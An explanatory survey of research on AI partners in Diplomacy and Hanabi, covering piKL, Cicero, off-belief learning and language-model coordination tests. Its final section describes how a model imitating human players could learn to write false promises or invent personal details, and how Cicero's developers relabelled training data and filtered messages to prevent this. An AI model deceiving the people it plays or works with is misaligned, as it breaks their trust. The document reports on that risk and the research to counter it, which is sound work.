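One remedy is to train a neural network on records of human games until it predicts the next move well, then use it as a model of the partner. Such networks tend to play worse than the people they imitate. Jacob and colleagues give the example of Maia, a chess program trained to imitate players within a narrow band of ratings. The version trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 is clearly weaker than they are because it copies their moves without the planning that produced them. The exception is very fast games, where people have to rely on intuition.

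Letting Maia look ahead a little also improved its predictions. Its accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.3% on players rated around 1900, but only from 51.1% to 51.3% on players rated around 1100. Stronger players probably look ahead more themselves, so doing the same helps more in predicting their moves.

Imitation is even riskier when players talk. In the Cicero paper, Bakhtin and colleagues call imitation brittle because a network can learn misleading links between words and moves. For example, people mostly discuss an attack when it makes sense, so a network might learn to expect the attack whenever somebody mentions it, even when it would be a blunder.

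The opposite remedy is to assume that every player maximises their own reward. A planner can then compute an equilibrium for the current turn and predict that each player will follow it. Jacob and colleagues found that these planners scored well against imitation programs but predicted human moves poorly. In the dilemma between Austria and Italy, such a planner always predicts an attack, so it would reject every alliance, even those a human Italy would have honoured.

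### piKL: weighing habit against advantage

Jacob and colleagues combined the two remedies in a method called piKL. It assumes that each player wants a high reward but also tends to stay close to an anchor policy, a model of typical human play learned by imitation. If *π* is the player's policy, *τ* the anchor and *u* the expected reward, the player maximises

*U*(*π*) = *u*(*π*) − *λ* · *D*(*π* ‖ *τ*).

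*D* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two policies differ. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an action's probability under *π* to its probability under *τ*, averaged over all actions using the probabilities in *π*. The result is zero if the policies are identical and becomes large if *π* often chooses actions that are rare under *τ*. *λ* sets how heavily departures from habit are penalized.

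If *Q*(*a*) is the expected reward of action *a*, the best policy under this rule gives each action a probability proportional to

*τ*(*a*) · exp(*Q*(*a*)/*λ*).

Suppose human players in Italy's place support Austria 80% of the time in positions like this one and attack 20%. Supporting is worth 1 centre to Italy and attacking is worth 2. Under the anchor, the odds of an attack are 1 to 4, and the extra centre multiplies these odds by exp(1/*λ*).

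With *λ* = 10, the multiplier is only 1.1, and the predicted chance of support stays near 78%. With *λ* = 1, the multiplier is 2.7 and the chance falls to about 60%. With *λ* = 0.2, the multiplier is 148 and the chance falls to about 3%. The larger *λ* is, the more the planner predicts that habit will outweigh advantage. Specifically, *λ* is the extra reward that multiplies a player's odds of choosing the better action by 2.7.

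When *λ* = 1, the best policy is a compromise between following the anchor and always attacking. If Italy follows the anchor exactly, it expects 1.2 centres and has no penalty. If it always attacks, it gets 2 centres but has a penalty of 1.61, leaving 0.39. The 60–40 mix gets 1.40 centres with a penalty of 0.11, leaving 1.29, the highest of any policy.

These predictions lead to different decisions. Suppose Austria gains one centre if it relies on Italy and Italy supports it, loses one if it relies on Italy and Italy attacks, and breaks even if it guards Trieste. Austria should then rely on Italy if the chance of support is above one half. It would rely on Italy with *λ* at 10 or 1 but guard Trieste with *λ* at 0.2.

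In most positions, the value of Italy's actions also depends on what Austria is likely to do, which depends in turn on what Italy is likely to do, so piKL works in rounds. In each round it calculates *Q* for every player against the others' average policies so far, applies the formula, and adds the result to the averages. The averages settle where no player could do better by changing only their own policy, counting the penalty. The Austria–Italy example needs only one round because attacking is worth exactly one centre more whatever the other player does.

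Jacob and colleagues tested piKL on 226 human games of Diplomacy without messages and had it play against six imitation programs at a time. With a fairly high *λ*, it predicted human moves about as well as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much. With a much lower *λ*, it beat planners that had no anchor by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy. Staying somewhat close to human play therefore made the agent stronger and a better predictor than planning without an anchor. In chess and Go, adding planning predicted human moves better than imitation alone, but in Diplomacy it only did about as well.

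### Diplodocus against human players

No single *λ* fits everyone. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) therefore gives its agent, Diplodocus, a range of values, as if each player came from a population of different types. If Austria thinks Italy is equally likely to have a *λ* of 10 or 0.2, it expects support about 40% of the time and guards Trieste. With a single middling value of 1, it would have taken the risk. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applies the same idea to Hanabi, where players have no motive to betray each other, so the range of *λ* represents partners of different skill.

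Diplodocus also used piKL during self-play training, with the human anchor fixed. Its estimates of a position's value are therefore based on roughly human play from that point on. It chose its own moves with a low *λ*, so it pursued its own advantage more strongly than it expected others to pursue theirs.

The researchers then ran a 200-game tournament without messages for 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six humans and one of four agents. The players knew that one of the seven was a program but not which one, and the researchers paid them by the hour to reduce their incentive to collude. The ranks in the table are among the 43 participants, human or not, who played at least five games, and are adjusted for the strength of their opponents and the countries they were assigned.

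| Agent | How it learned | Average score (± standard error) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with piKL, higher *λ* values | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with piKL, lower *λ* values included | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best reply to an imitation of human play | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The second-ranked player was a person who averaged 25% over 13 games. The errors are too large for the tournament to prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, as the researchers acknowledge. The results do show that Diplodocus plays at an expert level and that both versions scored far above DORA.

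Diplodocus's lead over BRBot is less certain. BRBot assumes that everyone else plays exactly like the imitation network, so it can learn to exploit blunders that the network makes but people rarely do. Against humans, its result was within the margin of error of both versions of Diplodocus. In a larger test among programs, however, BRBot scored 18% and the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%, with errors of about 1%.

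Three expert players also reviewed games by all four agents without knowing which was which. Each named one of the two Diplodocus agents as the partner they would most like to work with, though they disagreed about which. One of them wrote that DORA seemed to misjudge what humans were likely to do. In a game as Turkey, it repeatedly appeared to play as if Russia would not attack, and it did not account for players who wanted revenge.

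Researchers still use piKL. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on values computed with piKL. The model outperformed Cicero at Diplomacy without messages, using 1.5% as much training data. They tested it against other programs, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would predict people.

### How a promise changes the prediction

Cicero uses the same method in games with messages. Its anchor comes from a language model trained to predict human moves from the board, the recent orders and the conversation, so a new message can change the anchor. During play, Cicero predicts what the speaker will do from what people usually do after such a conversation and from what would benefit the speaker now, without ever labeling a message as honest or deceptive.

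In the earlier example with *λ* = 1, attacking is worth one centre more to Italy than supporting. If Italy has said nothing and the anchor gives support a 50% chance, Cicero's predicted chance of support is 27%. If Italy's promise raises the anchor to 80%, the prediction rises to 60%. With the same promise, the prediction would be only 3% if attacking were worth five centres more, and 92% if supporting were worth one centre more. A promise can therefore have a large effect on Cicero's prediction or almost none, depending on how much each move is worth.

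Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which Cicero plays France and is stuck in a fight with England. Cicero proposes a truce so that England can focus on Russia and France on Italy. They compare Cicero's plans after three possible replies from England.

If England agrees to leave the English Channel provided that France pulls its own fleet back, Cicero, playing France, puts the probability that England will withdraw at 85%. Cicero then moves its fleet away as agreed and starts to take its armies off the coast. If England answers that it cannot trust France after fighting all game, Cicero puts the probability of an attack at about 90%, keeps its armies in place and sends its fleet against Edinburgh.

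In the third version, England agrees but also asks Cicero, playing France, to move its armies out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero pulls back the fleet, since that part of the truce carries little risk and is still worth trying, but it leaves the armies in place because empty coasts would make it too vulnerable. It can make this choice without deciding whether England is lying.

Conversations in Diplomacy are private. If Cicero, playing Italy, discusses a move to Venice with Austria, it should not predict France's moves as if France knew the plan. Cicero therefore runs piKL separately for each other player, using only its own conversation with that player. The other players may also coordinate in conversations that Cicero cannot see. For example, Germany may have promised to support a French move into either the Ruhr or Munich, and in either case the two countries' orders will probably match.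 To account for this, Cicero samples 1,000 combinations of moves and gives more weight to those in which the other players' orders fit together as they tend to in human games.

Cicero uses six values of *λ*, from 0.001 to 0.3, measured in shares of the total score. Multiplying the odds of an action by 2.7 takes an advantage of 0.1 percentage points at the lowest value and 30 at the highest. Cicero raises all six values when a position's outcome is very uncertain, because the researchers had the impression that people respond less to small differences in such positions.

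A lie can still fool this method. If it reads like an ordinary honest promise, it moves the anchor just as far. Cicero can then correct its prediction only by considering the speaker's incentives, and that correction fails if Cicero underestimates what the speaker stands to gain.

### Testing an offer for signs of deception

A human player might prefer an explicit warning that an offer looks suspicious. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Diplomacy detector for offers that are too good to be true. The detector first translates a message into the moves the sender requests and promises. It then uses Cicero's estimates of future reward to compare what would happen if each player did or did not follow the proposal.

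Suppose again that Italy offers support if Austria leaves Trieste. Austria wins one centre if it accepts and Italy helps, loses one if it accepts and Italy attacks, and breaks even if it stays to guard Trieste. Italy wins a centre by attacking Trieste if it is empty, but nothing if Austria guards it. The detector calculates three numbers.

| Measure | What it compares | Result here |
|---|---|---|
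| Bait | Austria's reward from accepting or keeping to its own plan, if Italy keeps its promise | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Switch | Austria's reward from accepting, if Italy keeps or breaks its promise | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| Edge | Italy's reward from attacking, if Austria accepts or keeps to its own plan | 1 − 0 = 1 |

All three numbers are positive, so the offer is tempting, dangerous to accept and profitable to break. But they would be the same if Italy were sincere, because they measure only the opportunity for betrayal. The detector therefore passes them, together with a numerical representation of the message's wording, to a small neural network.

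The researchers tested the detector on 1,000 messages from the games that Peskov and colleagues had collected. The senders had marked 80 of these messages as lies. The detector flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies, so its precision (the share of its warnings that were correct) was 0.95. But it caught only 19 of the 80 lies, a recall of 0.238. In the single false alarm, Germany could have gained by betraying Russia but kept its word.

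For comparison, the researchers gave Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, the message, the board and the orders that Cicero expected from the sender. The model caught 55% of the lies but flagged almost half of all messages, and only 9.5% of its warnings were correct. Since 8% of all messages were lies, the warnings were little better than random guesses. The model tended to treat any difference between the expected orders and the promised ones as a lie, although a player usually has several reasonable moves. It was a small model, with 8 billion parameters, and a current one might do much better.

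Most of the lies the detector missed contained no definite proposal. In 41 of the 61 cases, it found no moves to analyse because the player was, for instance, feigning loyalty, inventing an excuse or withholding information. When people corrected the translations of messages into moves, recall rose only to 0.30.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran the detector on a larger collection of games that included both humans and Cicero. It flagged 1.4% of messages, and 73% of the warnings were correct. In these games, the reviewers could only check whether the sender's final orders matched the proposal, so they counted broken commitments, which are not always lies. The researchers have yet to test whether warnings help people during a live game. Players could take a warning seriously because there are so few false alarms, but the detector misses three out of four lies, so an offer without a warning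 is not necessarily safe.

### Do language models predict people well?

Diplomacy researchers had records of more than 100,000 human games, but most settings offer nothing similar. Language models might predict a partner without such records because they have learned from a vast amount of human writing. Models and people play differently, though, so predictions made the simplest way, by asking what the model itself would do, could be wrong.

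Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues found in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (2026) that leading models can play repeated rock-paper-scissors with deeper strategies than people use. Such a model could easily overestimate a human partner's foresight. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) reports that models use the same kinds of shortcuts as people but apply them more rigidly. Models trained to reason could find the equilibrium of a clear-cut game but struggled when they had to work out what the other player was thinking. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that models playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma detected an opponent's change of strategy within a few rounds, but adapted less well than people when the conditions of the game changed.

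To test prediction directly, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, collected 10,050 decisions people had made in bargaining, price negotiation, persuasion and two repeated games, one of them the prisoner's dilemma. The persuasion game resembles the problem of trusting an ally. In each of 20 rounds, a seller who profits from every sale sees whether a product is good and chooses whether to recommend it, and the buyer decides whether to believe the seller.

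The researchers gave each model the rules and the history up to a decision, then recorded the probability it assigned to each possible answer. They compared 120 pairs of models, each consisting of a base model, trained only to predict text, and the same model after alignment, the further training that makes its answers more helpful and acceptable to people. The base model's predictions correlated better with the human decisions in 213 comparisons, and the aligned model's in 22. Instructions to predict what a human would do, or to act selfishly, did not eliminate the base models' advantage.

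Shapira and colleagues explain that alignment teaches a model to expect behaviour that people approve of, but real players also bluff and retaliate. Their other results fit this explanation. Aligned models predicted better in games played only once, by about four to one, and in the first round of the longer games, before anyone had a reason to return a favour or take revenge.

The comparison shows only which model in a pair predicts better, and the better one may still predict poorly. The researchers dropped about half of the 480 possible comparisons because both models' predictions correlated too weakly with what people did or because a model gave too little probability to the permitted answers. The people were also playing against language models, mostly without knowing it, and might have treated human opponents differently. Still, the results suggest that an aligned chatbot is a poor anchor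 for a long relationship. It may predict a stranger's opening move quite well and then misjudge how the same person reacts to a broken promise.

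## Hanabi: sharing conventions with a stranger

A promise of support in Diplomacy can fail because the player who made it gains by breaking it. Nobody in Hanabi gains by hurting the team, but two excellent players can still ruin each other's game when one doesn't understand what the other means by a hint.

The more meaning a team gives each hint, the better it scores and the harder it is for a newcomer to join. Bard and colleagues describe an extreme case in HatBot, a hand-written program for five players. Each player holds four cards and might play or discard any one of them, which makes eight possible actions. There are also eight kinds of hint, since a player can point out a colour or a rank to any of four teammates. HatBot numbers the actions, works out the best one for each teammate, adds up the numbers of those best actions, and divides by eight. The remainder decides which kind of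 hint it gives.

Suppose the four actions have the numbers 2, 5, 1 and 6. They add up to 14, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 8. The teammate whose number is 1 can see the other three hands and work out their numbers, 2, 5 and 6, which add up to 13. Only adding 1 gives a remainder of 6, so this player knows which action to take. The other three work out their actions the same way. A stranger who doesn't know the convention would learn only that, say, one card is red. A related program, which encodes facts about the cards instead of advice, averages 24.89 points out of 25.

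### Codes that nobody wrote

Agents trained by self-play invent their own codes. Bard and colleagues tested ten agents from separate training runs in the two-player game. Each scored 20 or more with a copy of itself, but scores fell sharply when the agents were paired with each other, and some agents scored almost nothing with any of the others. One agent used colour hints to mean that its teammate could discard the fourth card. Another used the choice of colour to show which card to play. The researchers tried to pair the learned agents with SmartBot, another hand-written program, but SmartBot crashed every time because the learned agents made moves that its rules assumed nobody would make.

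Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used a stronger training method and measured how far agents' scores fell with unfamiliar partners. Their twelve self-play agents averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves and 2.52 with each other. In one pair, the first agent hinted a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second card.

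### Other-play: no codes built on labels

Hu and colleagues explain their remedy with a simple game. You and a stranger each choose one of ten levers without talking. Nine give 1 point if you both choose the same one, and the tenth gives 0.9 if you both choose it. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine, because it and its copy learn to choose the same lever. But a separately trained agent may well settle on a different one. The two match with probability 1/9, for an expected score of 0.11. They would score much higher if both chose the 0.9 lever, the only one they can each single out from the rules alone.

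Other-play finds this lever by changing what the agent practises against. It starts from a list of the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling the game that make no difference to the score, such as swapping two levers that both pay 1. In each training game, the agent's partner is a copy of itself that sees the game under a random relabelling *φ*. The agent maximises

the average over all *φ* of *J*(*π*₁, *φ*(*π*₂)),

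where *J* is the expected score, *π*₁ is the agent's policy and *φ*(*π*₂) is its partner's policy after the relabelling. If the agent chooses one of the nine equal levers, its relabelled partner chooses the same one only a ninth of the time. If it chooses the 0.9 lever, the partner always does too, because no relabelling can swap that lever with another.

The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so during training one player's red may be the other's blue. A code in which red means "discard" and blue means "play" then fails, so the agents never settle on it. Ranks can still carry meaning because a 1 always has to be played before a 2.

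Other-play raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Adding a second task, in which the agent also had to predict whether its cards were playable, raised it to 22.07. The agents still averaged about 24 points with their own copies, so the private colour codes had added almost nothing to the scores of even the teams that used them. Some codes survived because they treat all colours alike. For example, one agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

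Cross-play among agents from one laboratory might be too easy a test, since independent developers would write their programs differently. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* by training other-play agents with 22 variants of the same program. Half of the variants played too badly to keep. Among the rest, agents scored about the same with partners from a different variant (4.85) as with partners from their own (4.89). The test used Yokai, a newer cooperative game, and the variants all came from one team, so it can't fully stand in for a test with independent developers.

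Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and lost all their lives in 45% of games with the former and 85% with the latter. Teams kept their points after losing all their lives, which the official rules don't allow. The same self-play agent scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random seed, so an agent can do well in an easy cross-play test and still score poorly with people.

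### Off-belief learning: taking hints at face value

Other-play removes only the conventions that depend on interchangeable labels. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) asked how well an agent could play if it assumed no conventions at all. If your partner tells you that a card is green, you know that it is green. Hu and colleagues call this grounded information. You might also infer that the card is safe to play, but that inference holds only if your partner follows the convention you have in mind.

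An off-belief agent interprets every past move as if its partner had chosen it at random, but plans as if everybody will play sensibly from now on. Suppose you are such an agent and your partner points out your only red card, when the red stack is empty and you can see no other red cards. Each colour has ten cards, three of them 1s, so the chance that yours is a 1 is 30%. A random partner would be equally likely to give this hint whatever the card's rank, so the hint doesn't change that chance, and you wait for a second one. Your partner can expect you to play the card once you know its colour and rank, so the second hint is worth giving.

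To build such an agent, the researchers first train a separate network to guess the agent's hidden cards on the assumption that all past moves were random. At each step, they replace the agent's real hand with one drawn from these guesses, play the game forward one turn, and use the result to update the agent's policy. This keeps codes from forming. If a partner used "red" to mean "your fifth card is playable", the fifth card in the redrawn hand would be no more likely to be playable than before, so the agent would gain nothing by obeying the code.

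The method can be repeated. A level 2 agent assumes that its partner's past moves came from a level 1 agent, which tends to share useful facts. Suppose a level 1 partner would give the red hint 60% of the time if the card is a 1 and 10% of the time otherwise. The hint then raises the chance of a 1 from 30% to 0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 72%. Conventions return, but each depends on the level below. Hu and colleagues prove that a given starting policy always leads to the same result, so two developers who both start from random play should end up with compatible agents.

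The table gives the same paper's average scores in two-player Hanabi. The last column shows scores with a program trained to imitate human games.

| Training method | With itself | In cross-play | With the imitator of humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

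Level 1 scores almost 21 points without any conventions. Both the colour and the rank were known for more than 60% of the cards it played. Because it takes hints literally, it scores about three points less than other-play when paired with its own copies, but five points more when paired with the human imitator. Level 4 makes up the three points and scores even higher than level 1 with the imitator.

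### Cat and Dog

Hu and colleagues also designed a small game that isolates the choice between a safe move and an uncertain signal. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues used this game, under the name Cat & Dog, to test language models in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026).

Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, has to guess which. The two share all gains and losses. A correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10, or Bob can decline to guess and take 0.5. Alice moves first. She can give up 5 to remove the wall, so that Bob sees the animal and guesses correctly, which leaves them with 5. She can signal to Bob for free by turning on a light on his side or leaving it off. Or she can end the game and take 1.

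If Alice signals and Bob understands her with probability *p*, their expected score is 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10. This is more than the 5 they would get by removing the wall only if *p* is above 75%. The rules don't specify whether the light means a cat or a dog, so for two strangers *p* is about one half and the expected score from signalling is about zero, which means Alice should remove the wall.

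In Hu and colleagues' tests, self-play agents used the light, winning 10 about half the time and losing 10 the rest. Off-belief agents removed the wall every time. An off-belief Bob treats the light as random, so he would decline to guess, and signalling would earn Alice only 0.5. Agents trained as the best reply to a random partner ended the game for a reward of 1, because they expected Bob to keep playing at random even after seeing the animal.

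Hayler and colleagues gave language models the full rules and told them to aim for a high score with unfamiliar partners, but many still signalled. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro as Alice reasoned that neither code was better, then turned on the light to signal a cat. GPT-5.2 as Bob decided that a light naturally meant a dog. Several models, including Grok 4.1 Fast, turned on the light whichever animal they saw, which gave Bob no information.

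The models may have relied on a similar partner using the same code. The researchers tested this by telling each model that it was playing with an identical copy of itself. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. A copy with a consistent code could have earned 10 in every game, but GPT-5.2 left the light on for both animals.

The researchers also had models write programs for both roles. The programs averaged 9.75 points when one program played both roles but −0.51 when paired with programs by other models. Many used alphabetical order, putting "cat" before "dog" and "off" before "on" (though some models wrongly put "on" first). Others treated the light as a binary digit. Even a consistent alphabetical rule would fail across languages, because in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

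More reasoning helped some models and hurt others. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at low reasoning effort but removed it 74% of the time at high effort. Grok 4.5 rose from 26% to 49%, and GPT-5.6 Sol only from 6% to 11%, far below the older GPT-5.2. With GPT-5 mini playing both roles, the average score fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort, because longer reasoning made the model more likely to adopt a convention that its partner had never agreed to. The small Qwen3-14B removed the wall almost every time, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking kept signalling.

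### Agreeing on principles in advance

Two developers can't agree on a code for every situation their agents may meet, but they could agree on how the agents should choose a plan. Hayler and colleagues call a short written text for this purpose a coordination-friendly definition, and compare it to the constitutions that some developers use to make models safe. Under their definition, a model should avoid any plan that relies on a signal that could just as well have meant something else, or on roles that the players could just as well have swapped.

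With this text in their prompts, four models from different developers removed the wall in every game and scored 5 in all sixteen pairings. Worked examples of good coordination in other games did not have the same effect. Each pairing played only five games, but the scores never varied.

The same text lowered scores in a ten-round version of the game, where players have time to build a code. Suppose Alice signals in the first round and Bob has to guess what she means. They win or lose 10, but either way Bob learns what her signal meant. If she sticks to it, they can earn 90 in the other nine rounds, for a total of 100 or 80. Removing the wall every round earns only 50. Without the text, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 with a copy of itself and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With it, both models removed the wall every round and scored 50. Hayler and colleagues note that off-belief learning would have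 the same weakness, because it disregards any code that forms during play.

The text also did not improve scores in a small version of Hanabi with three colours and three ranks. Most failures came from mismatched conventions. Often the player receiving a hint assumed that every hinted card was meant to be played, while the player giving the hint did not have that rule in mind. A warning against arbitrary conventions is less useful in a game where players need some conventions to do well.

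### Language models in the full game

In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) had 17 language models play full Hanabi, each in teams of two to five copies of itself. The best, including o3 and Grok 3 Mini, averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with about 18 to 23 for experienced people. These models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

Part of the gap comes from keeping track of the cards, not from conventions. Models scored best when a program listed what each card could still be. When they had to track this themselves, o3 lost about 1.2 points, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each lost about 3.7.

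Ramesh and colleagues also tested one mixed team. Teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3 points, and teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9. Replacing one o4-mini player with Grok 3 Mini raised the score by about 1.7 points, which put the mixed team between the two. Self-play agents, by contrast, score far lower when they change partners. The two models may share enough human conventions from their training text to understand each other, but one pair of models is weak evidence for that.

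### What people make of these partners

The agents that score best are not always the partners people like best. In a 2021 experiment by Siu and colleagues, people scored about as well with an other-play agent as with a rule-based program, but clearly preferred the program. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) followed this up with 241 people. Each played four games with one agent and four with another, without knowing which agents they were, and then rated them. Better cross-play scores did not reliably bring better ratings. However, off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings for teamwork, and people preferred them to rule-based agents. People may therefore have disliked how the earlier agent played more than the fact that it had learned by itself.

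Experts also find it difficult to play with strangers. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, researchers paired players of varied skill with one of two AI agents or with an expert who had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. They gave everyone random usernames and made the agents pause longer over harder moves, so that players could not easily identify their partners. Both agents, which had learned from human games, outscored the experts overall. Many experienced players mostly play with people they know and discuss their strategy after each game.

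It is less clear whether an agent needs human data to play well with people. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory held a contest in which 21 people played two games with each of seven agents. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) describes the winner, which had trained with a model of human decisions. It averaged 16.5 points, four more than an off-belief agent.

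Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built a larger test in which models of human players stand in for people. They first trained these stand-ins to imitate human play in 101,096 two-player games from the website hanab.live. With imitation alone, the stand-ins lost all their lives in 11% to 18% of games with copies of themselves. The researchers then improved them through self-play, with a penalty, much like the one in piKL, for straying from human play. The finished stand-ins almost never lost all their lives, and their first choice still matched the human player's move 63% of the time.

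Outside agents play 1,000 games with the stand-ins and score zero whenever the team loses all its lives. The organisers have released only 1,858 of the two-player games for training.

| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best reply to an imitator of the released games | 19.41 | 20 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
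| DeepSeek-R1, given the website's conventions | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 |

Off-belief learning ranked first without using any human data. But a best reply that Dizdarević and colleagues trained on their full collection of games scored 22.59. Human data therefore seems to help if there is enough of it, although this agent had an advantage because it learned from the same games as the stand-ins.

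Other-play's median of 19 is far above its mean because many of its games went well and others ended in zero. An average can hide this split, which matters to anyone who has to rely on the partner. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that played only 100 games, scored zero in at least half of them. Giving it a written description of the website's conventions nearly doubled its mean score. Ramesh and colleagues reported about 14 points for the same model in two-player games, but in those games the model played with a copy of itself and kept its points after losing all its lives.

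The stand-ins are based on games from players who all follow one family of conventions, so an agent that plays well with them might still confuse a beginner. Dizdarević and colleagues have not yet tested the stand-ins with live players.

### Goodwill is not enough

Hayler and colleagues mention a video of two Waymo self-driving cars that met at a narrow passage and hesitated, each trying to let the other through. They were stuck because neither could predict what the other would do, and yielding more would only have kept them there longer. An agent therefore needs to be predictable to its partner as well as well-intentioned, and it can be either one without the other.

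Hanabi tests only the first of these, because its players have no reason to deceive each other. Even a perfect score with strangers would not be evidence that an agent stays honest when it could gain by lying.

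## How Cicero ties its messages to its plans

Diplomacy players can gain by lying, so a language model trained to imitate them may learn to lie too. It may also write promises with no plan behind them. In SuperDataScience's *Astonishing CICERO negotiates and builds trust with humans using natural language* (2023), Alexander Miller, one of Cicero's developers at Meta, says that a model trained only on old conversations sounds like a Diplomacy player but proposes moves to places its units can't reach. The developers therefore had a planning program choose Cicero's moves and a language model put them into words.

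To write a message, Cicero first predicts what everyone will do and chooses its own moves. It then picks a move to suggest to the listener, generates candidate messages and filters them. It plans again whenever it sends or receives a message. When the turn ends, it plays the moves in its latest plan.

### From predictions to an intent

Cicero predicts the other players' moves with piKL, which weighs what people usually do against what would benefit them. It considers up to 35 sets of orders for each player. Some come from a model that takes the conversation as input. Others come from self-play, which lets Cicero also find good moves that nobody has mentioned.

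Weighing the benefits of its moves protects Cicero from a trick that works on programs that only imitate human players. Bakhtin and colleagues describe a position in which an imitation program, playing England, put the chance that it would send an army to Norway at 94%. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send it to Belgium instead, although England had not agreed to this. The program then put the chance of sending the army to Belgium at 85%, because in human games such thanks usually follow a real agreement.

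Cicero then forms an intent, a set of planned moves for itself and the message's recipient, and generates the message from it. The moves it plans for itself are the ones it would play if the turn ended now.

Cicero also bases its messages on a move it picks for the listener. Suppose Cicero is Austria and plans to move from Vienna to Bohemia. It estimates a 50% chance that Italy will stay put, a 27% chance that it will attack Trieste, a 20% chance that it will support the move into Bohemia, and a 3% chance that it will retreat south. Cicero drops any option less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one, which rules out the retreat. It also drops moves that people would rarely discuss at this point in a conversation. From the rest, it picks the option that is best for itself, so it asks Italy for support. Italy's interests count only because they affect how likely Italy is to agree.

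Cicero's promises about the current turn come from its actual plan. An intent also covers the next turn, but a model of human play fills in those moves without any planning, so a promise about next year is a guess at what a person would do.

### Learning to write what it plans

The language model had to learn from examples that paired each message with the plan behind it. The researchers had almost 13 million messages from 40,408 games, but no record of what the senders were planning as they wrote. The orders they submitted at the end of the turn were a poor substitute, because a sender may have lied or changed plans after writing.

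Suppose England promises France to stay out of Belgium and then attacks Belgium. If the researchers labeled the promise with the attack, the language model would learn that players who plan to attack Belgium promise to stay out. It would then write false promises whenever Cicero planned an attack.

The researchers trained a second model to predict players' orders from their conversations, and used its predictions as labels. They trained this model only on turns in which the players seemed truthful. To find these turns, they estimated how likely a player was to write a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" at the start of the next turn, and left out the 5% of turns where this was most likely.

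The second model then labelled every message in the collection. For each one, its input was only the conversation up to that point, followed by two invented lines in which both players said they had entered their orders. These lines made it predict moves that fitted an agreement. England's false promise would therefore get the label "stay out of Belgium". The lie stays in the training data, but the language model learns it as an honest statement of a peaceful plan.

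To test the labels, Bakhtin and colleagues marked 194 messages by hand with the orders they mentioned. The simplest version of the second model predicted those orders for 77% of the messages. Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy conversations raised this to 87%, and adding the invented lines raised it to 93%. Keeping only truthful turns then raised it to 97%, a gain of about eight messages.

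This training teaches the model to write messages that match its plans, but not to reveal those plans. If a player says nothing about a coming attack, the researchers have no false sentence to relabel.

Two expert players then rated messages that three versions of the language model generated for 126 positions. They did not know which version each message came from, but both had co-written the paper and had picked the positions for being interesting.

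| What the model saw | Fits the board | Fits the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Even when the dialogue model was given the intent, nine of its 126 messages did not fit the plan. The messages had not been through Cicero's filters, which exist partly to catch such cases.

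### Filtering out nonsense and contradictions

The first group of filters consists of 16 classifiers that detect nonsense. They were trained to tell real messages from altered ones, such as a message with "Paris" changed to "Picardy". They caught 83% of the nonsense in a test on 362 messages, and in Cicero's league games they rejected 53% of what the language model wrote. The model also tends to produce false details about a personal life. Miller recalls that when a player once asked Cicero where it was, it apologised for having been on a call with its girlfriend. Other filters block words such as "timezone" and "internet" to prevent such messages.

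A separate filter checks whether the message contradicts the plan. It calculates how likely Cicero's intended orders would seem before and after the message. If Cicero intends to attack Belgium, a promise to stay out makes the attack seem less likely, so the filter rejects the promise.

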